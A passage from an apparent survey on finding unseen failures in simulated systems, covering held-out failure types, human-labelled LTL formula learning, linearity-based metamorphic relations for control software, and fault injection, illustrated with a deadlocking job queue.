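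Small groups make the results uncertain. Dória and Campos had only three hangs in their main dataset, so recall for hangs could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Ye and colleagues proved that a certain number of validation examples is enough to estimate a change in recall. If a share α of the examples are anomalies and the error must stay below ε, this number grows in proportion to 1/(α²ε²). Halving the share of anomalies therefore roughly quadruples it.

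Several studies carry out part of this test. Ye et al. and Wang hold out whole types and report results for each. *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection* (2026) divides industrial defects into seen and unseen categories. *IMPACT* reports results separately for each labelled class but combines the unseen classes into one figure. OAT's test on multi-agent runs changed the domain but did not hold out a type of failure. None of these studies uses the learned detector to steer a search.

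Dória and Campos also left out one kind of failure at a time, but they tested whether a classifier could label the missing kind. It labeled none of the 42 failures correctly, because it could only assign the kinds it had trained on. Their separate detector caught 91% and 94% of failures under two new workloads, but those failures came from the same kinds of injected fault. Neither result shows how well the detector would find a new kind of failure.

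Even the full test is probably too optimistic, because someone already knew about the held-out failure type and set up the simulator to produce it. Emmott and colleagues cite Murphy's law and write that "machines will always find new ways to fail".

### Asking people where formulas disagree

One partial remedy is to ask a person about behaviour that has not yet occurred. Roy and Huang's program, published in November 2026, asks a person to label traces on which its candidate formulas disagree. The candidates are all the LTL formulas up to a chosen size that fit the labelled traces. The program takes one of the smallest as its hypothesis and compares it with the other candidates one at a time, looking for a trace that separates the two. The label for that trace rules out one of them, along with every other formula it contradicts. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and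 the program drops the other candidate without asking.

For the queue, the labelled traces fit both F falls, meaning the backlog eventually falls, and G ¬(over ten), meaning it never exceeds ten. Only the second formula holds for a run in which the backlog neither falls nor exceeds ten, so the program could request a label for such a run before anyone had seen a deadlock.

The person may not be able to answer, though, because a deadlock with three waiting jobs and a day with an empty queue produce the same record, in which neither event is ever true. Someone who thinks of the empty queue will accept the trace, and the program will then discard F falls, the formula that would have caught the deadlock.

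Roy and Huang prove that if the program compares the hypothesis with every rival, it ends with a formula equivalent to the intended one. The proof assumes that the intended formula is among the candidates and that every label is correct. In a simulated environment, the two formulas are certain to agree only on traces that the environment can produce.

Formula size is limited in practice. For formulas of up to size 8, the program generated as many as 5.1 million candidates. One run with a limit of 9 generated 31.4 million candidates and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

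The person can also give hints, such as that something required is missing. When hints restricted the search, correct ones reduced the number of questions by up to 16%, but incorrect ones reduced successful runs from all 100 to 74 when any sequence of events was possible, and from all 80 to 43 in simulated environments. Using the hints only to decide which rivals to compare first avoided this problem.

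Random simulation was a poor substitute for these questions. A faster version of the method, which compared only three rival formulas at a time, returned 135 wrong formulas in the simulated environments. Running 60 random tests on each wrong formula exposed only three of the 135.

### Relations derived from design assumptions

Engineers can also derive checks from the theory behind a design instead of from its past runs. Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Testing CPS with Design Assumptions-Based Metamorphic Relations and Genetic Programming*, do this for control software that engineers designed on the assumption that the system is linear. If R[r] is the system's response to a command r, such as a drone's target altitude over time, linearity implies three relations:

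- R[r₁ + r₂] = R[r₁] + R[r₂], so the response to two commands added together is the sum of the separate responses.
- R[αr] = αR[r], so doubling the command doubles the response.
- If the command comes later by a time δ, the response comes later by δ.

These are metamorphic relations, which connect the results of several tests. The tester runs the drone with two simple commands, combines them into a new one, and uses the first two responses to calculate the expected response to the new command. The distance between the expected and actual responses shows how badly the relation fails. In a simplified drone model, adding and delaying commands worked as predicted, but doubling a command did not double the response.

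The method needs neither faulty traces nor a requirement specific to the command's shape. A genetic search combines commands to break the relations, while avoiding runs in which the drone strays far from its target. Mandrioli and colleagues exclude these runs as trivial failures because extreme commands can easily cause them. In tests on three systems, from the car, drone and aircraft industries, the genetic search broke the relations without causing trivial failures, but random generation did not.

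A broken relation shows that the design theory no longer predicts the system's behaviour, but an engineer still has to judge whether the behaviour is harmful. The three relations also apply only to systems designed to be linear. They do not apply to a queue, because doubling the arrivals can increase the backlog by much more than a factor of two.

A tester could check other assumptions the queue's designers may have made, such as that adding a worker never reduces the number of finished jobs. This check would catch a deadlock that occurs only with the extra worker, even if nobody had thought of deadlocks, but it would miss one that occurs with or without that worker.

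### Injecting faults to obtain labels

Fault injection means deliberately breaking part of a system to see what happens. It can extend a simulator's output with faulty traces of kinds that have not yet occurred. In the queue, a tester could make an agent hold a job forever or lose a message, and then record the backlog.

Labels should describe what happened in the run, because many injected faults do no visible harm. In the main Linux dataset that Dória and Campos used, only 42 of the 188 runs with an injected fault ended in an observed failure. Labelling all 188 as faulty would have trained a detector to flag many runs with no observed failure.

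The choice of faults matters too. *IMPACT* creates artificial anomalies by altering its internal representation of normal examples in the directions that most increase its errors. When it had labels for only one class, replacing these alterations with random noise reduced its AUC on the seizure recordings from 75.7% to 62.9%, little better than the 60.9% it achieved with no artificial anomalies.

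Injected faults are also limited by what people can imagine. Dória and Campos acknowledge that their injected faults may not cover the full range of failures in real use. For ATLAS, Wang recommends the version with generic failures because no catalogue of defects is complete. A tester who injects several kinds of fault can keep at least one kind out of training and use it for the held-out test.
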